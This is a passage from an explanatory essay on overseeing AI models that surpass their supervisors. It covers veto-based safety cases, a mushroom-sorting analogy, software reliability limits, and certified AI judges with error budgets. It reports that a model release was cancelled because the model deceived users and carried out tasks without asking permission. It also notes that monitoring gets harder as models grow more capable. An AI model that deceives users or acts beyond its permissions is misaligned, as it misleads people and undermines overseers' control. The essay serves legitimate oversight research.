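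InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want to limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and to loosen the limits as confidence in safety methods grows. To exceed the first limit, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model. OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable. If so, detection rates may fall as students surpass their supervisors, and the same low number of flags would then justify less trust in each new model.

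### What an overseer can do with one-sided evidence

These checks would keep much of their value even if they couldn't certify a student, because their most direct use is to veto one. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that under OpenAI's guidelines, several senior managers review the safety case, and each can stop the training run. A developer can hold a model back without proving that it is bad everywhere. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it deceived users more often than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

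A veto does harm when the alternative is worse. If the aunt rejects her nephew over one contradiction, the family goes back to relying on her, and she may make far more mistakes than he does. A veto therefore makes most sense when the failure is serious or a good alternative is available, as the earlier Astra was for OpenAI.

The checks can also direct scarce expertise to the photographs most likely to be wrong. Suppose the nephew has 100 of the 1,000 photographs wrong, and the aunt finds 30 pairs, with no photograph in common, in which he put the same mushroom in different piles. Those 60 photographs contain exactly 30 mistakes, one in each pair, whereas 60 chosen at random would contain about six. If she sends them to a mycologist, he will correct all 30, but the nephew's error rate on the other 940 will still be about 7%.

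Another option is to trust the student only where the evidence is strongest. The family might accept the nephew's judgment on common species, for which the checks have a good detection rate, and leave rare ones in the forest. Littlewood and Strigini recommend something similar for software. Under guidelines for British nuclear power stations, for instance, engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in every 10,000 times it was needed. A plant that needs more safety than that has to get it from separate mechanisms.

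The family could add a separate mechanism by eating only what the aunt and her nephew both call edible. If each wrongly accepts 5% of poisonous mushrooms and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both accept only one in 400. But Littlewood and Strigini warn that even programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. If the aunt and nephew make exactly the same mistakes, they will both accept one poisonous mushroom in 20.

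The family can also choose whose answer to use for each photograph. If the aunt has correctly verified 30 of her nephew's mistakes, she can use her own answers for those and his for the rest. The result has exactly 30 fewer mistakes than his original sorting, regardless of which of the two is better overall, and she doesn't need a certificate to do this.

Deciding when to defer on the remaining photographs is harder. Gan and colleagues developed a method for this kind of problem, in which a model scores each attempt by an AI agent to judge whether it completed its task. The model decides the clear cases and leaves the rest to people. The developers set an error budget, such as 10%, and use labelled examples to find how many cases the model can decide without exceeding it.

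Gan and colleagues trained a judge with 4 billion parameters that could take over rejecting failed attempts. With a budget of 10%, it could decide about 30% of all attempts in a collection of tool-use tasks and 59% in a collection of web tasks. A simpler certification method, which treated repeated attempts at a task as independent, allowed a judge to decide 98% of the cases in another collection with a budget of 20%. But when Gan and colleagues repeatedly drew new samples of tasks, the judge exceeded its budget in 17.5% of the samples, although the method was supposed to limit this to at most 5%. Their own method estimates the risk by drawing whole tasks instead of single attempts. In simulations with known answers, the budget was exceeded in at most 1% of trials with this method.

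The method needs labels to set the threshold, so it can't by itself establish where to trust a student on questions that nobody can answer. It also doesn't help when a judge's input lacks the evidence it needs. In one collection of software repairs, hidden tests determined whether each repair had worked, but the record of the agent's work didn't include those tests. None of the judges did well there, including those built on the strongest models.
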